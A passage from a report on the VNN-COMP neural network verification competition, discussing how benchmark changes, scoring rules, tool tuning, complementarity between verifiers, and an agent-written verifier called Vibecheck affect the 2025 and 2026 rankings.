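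A tool's rank can change even when its code does not. NeuralSAT's team submitted the same version in both years, and it came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Two other tools overtook it, one of them new, and the benchmarks and the rules for checking counterexamples changed as well. NeuralSAT also lost 89 points to penalties on safeNLP, one more than the 88 that separated it from third place.

Comparing the number of settled instances avoids the effect of normalisation, but the benchmarks still change between years. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 ReluSplitter instances in 2025 and all 120 in 2026. The proposers had removed 100 instances, and if these were the hard ones, the tool need not have improved.

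Scores also no longer reflect how fast a tool is. Until 2024 fast tools could earn a time bonus, but since 2025 every correct answer within the time limit has earned the same number of points. On the first ACAS Xu instance of 2026, PyRAT needed 2.1 seconds and NNV needed 98.3, and both got 10 points. The organisers still publish the running times, but when several tools solve a benchmark completely, their scores on it can no longer show progress.

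Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. These benchmarks would need the same files, time limits and hardware each year, and instances hard enough to leave room for improvement. ACAS Xu has kept the same 186 checks, but three tools now settle all of them.

### Tools adapted to the benchmarks

Teams see the benchmarks before they finish their tools. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gives a deadline of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for tool scripts. The final instances may still be new to the teams, because they choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. Tuning therefore fits a tool more to a family of networks and properties than to individual instances.

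The NNV team says it chooses its methods to suit each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version for everything except reproducing the competition results, so a user who downloads the recommended version is running a different program from the one that won.

The NeuralSAT team says that its tool runs on all the benchmarks without tuning. It reached 74 percent of the winner's score despite the penalties on safeNLP. This is some evidence that a good verifier can do well without special settings, although its developers had seen earlier editions of most of the benchmarks.

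In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) objects to VNN-COMP mainly because ranking verifiers by total score makes it look as if one tool were best everywhere. His study took the user's side, running eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from the research literature (41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10), with 100 images per classifier. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

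To test this, König measured what each tool adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only that tool solves. Its Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the number of solved instances it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the tools could join. This divides the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solve it.

Suppose tool A solves instances 1 to 8, tool B solves 1 to 7, and tool C solves only 9 and 10:

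| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Ranking the verifiers by solved instances puts C last, but a user who already has A would solve two more instances by adding C and no more by adding B.

König found that the best verifiers strongly complement one another, and that this was also true in the competition's 2022 results. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN did about equally well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. In his own tests on ReLU classifiers for MNIST, at least one of three GPU-based tools solved 2,308 of 2,500 instances, and all three solved the same 948. A single weak tool could also produce this gap, so judging complementarity also requires looking at each tool's marginal contribution.

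The 2026 results look more one-sided. α,β-CROWN settled at least as many instances as any other tool on every regular benchmark except ViT and TinyImageNet. But the tools still complement each other to some extent. On the challenging certified training benchmark, Vibecheck found a counterexample that no other tool found, and NeuralSAT proved at least two instances that Vibecheck did not, although Vibecheck settled 13 more overall. It still makes sense to try several tools on a hard problem.

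König also points out a problem with comparing tools that run on different hardware. A GPU-based tool usually uses the whole graphics processor for one query, while a CPU-based tool can run a separate query on each core. On a machine with 64 cores, a tool that needs 60 seconds per query on one core could finish 64 queries in about a minute. The competition gives tools one instance at a time, so it does not measure this throughput. The organisers' list of ideas includes a mode for processing instances in batches.

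Automatic configuration could make tuning less of an advantage for experts. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and 30 settings with two options each give more than a billion combinations. A configuration program tries some of these on sample instances and keeps the best. Kaulen and Hoos published a paper on doing this for α,β-CROWN in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues cite it on the complexity of setting up a leading verifier. Earlier work by König, Hoos and others, cited in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), combined configuration with a portfolio, a group of solvers that share the work.

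If every team used the same configuration program with the same computing budget, the scores would depend less on how much time each team spent tuning its tool. The program would have to choose settings using sample instances separate from the scored ones, or it would fit the settings to the test. The organisers say they want to reduce tuning but have not said how.

### Vibecheck and the cost of a high score

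Bak and Wehbe wrote Vibecheck in two months with a coding agent, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. It scored 97 percent as many points as α,β-CROWN, whose developers have published its methods in a series of papers since 2018. nnenum, an older verifier from the same Stony Brook group as Vibecheck, came eleventh with 489.3 points. The comparison with nnenum slightly favors Vibecheck, because nnenum runs without a graphics processor and supports fewer kinds of network.

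Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and other published techniques. Its developers describe only its GPU-based branch and bound as "maybe new". So most of the ideas needed for second place were already public, and the remaining work was to combine them in one fast program. A coding agent can now do much of that work. A large jump in a team's score may therefore come from catching up with known methods, even if the field as a whole cannot prove anything new.

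The competition also suits coding agents unusually well because the benchmarks, scoring scripts and past results are public. An agent can change a verifier, run it and immediately see whether it solves more instances. A verifier built this way could do very well on the benchmarks but much worse on networks not used in its development.

Vibecheck averaged 92 points on the five benchmarks that were new in 2026 and 95 on the rest of the regular track. The small drop suggests that the tool is not fitted only to old problems, but the new benchmarks were also public before the deadline. A stronger test would use benchmarks that the organisers keep secret until every team has submitted its tool. This would be just as useful for testing the tools that people wrote by hand.

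### The networks in the competition and the networks in use

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, about 1,270 times as many as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their current flagship models.

The gap is about as wide for vision transformers. The two networks in the ViT benchmark have at most 76,000 weights each, while the smallest of the original vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, has 86 million. The proposers also replaced the transformer's standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Their networks classify only 60 and 62 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, far below what an ordinary classifier achieves.

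Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint by members of the NeuralSAT team on ZonoGPT, a method intended as a step towards verifying large GPT models. But the ViT results show that even very small transformers are still difficult to verify.

How much the gap matters depends on the user. The competition's network sizes are realistic for controlling a drone or advising a pilot, where networks can be small, but not for running a chatbot. The safeNLP proposers suggest using a small verified network to screen messages before they reach a larger model, though a proof about the small network would not cover the larger one.
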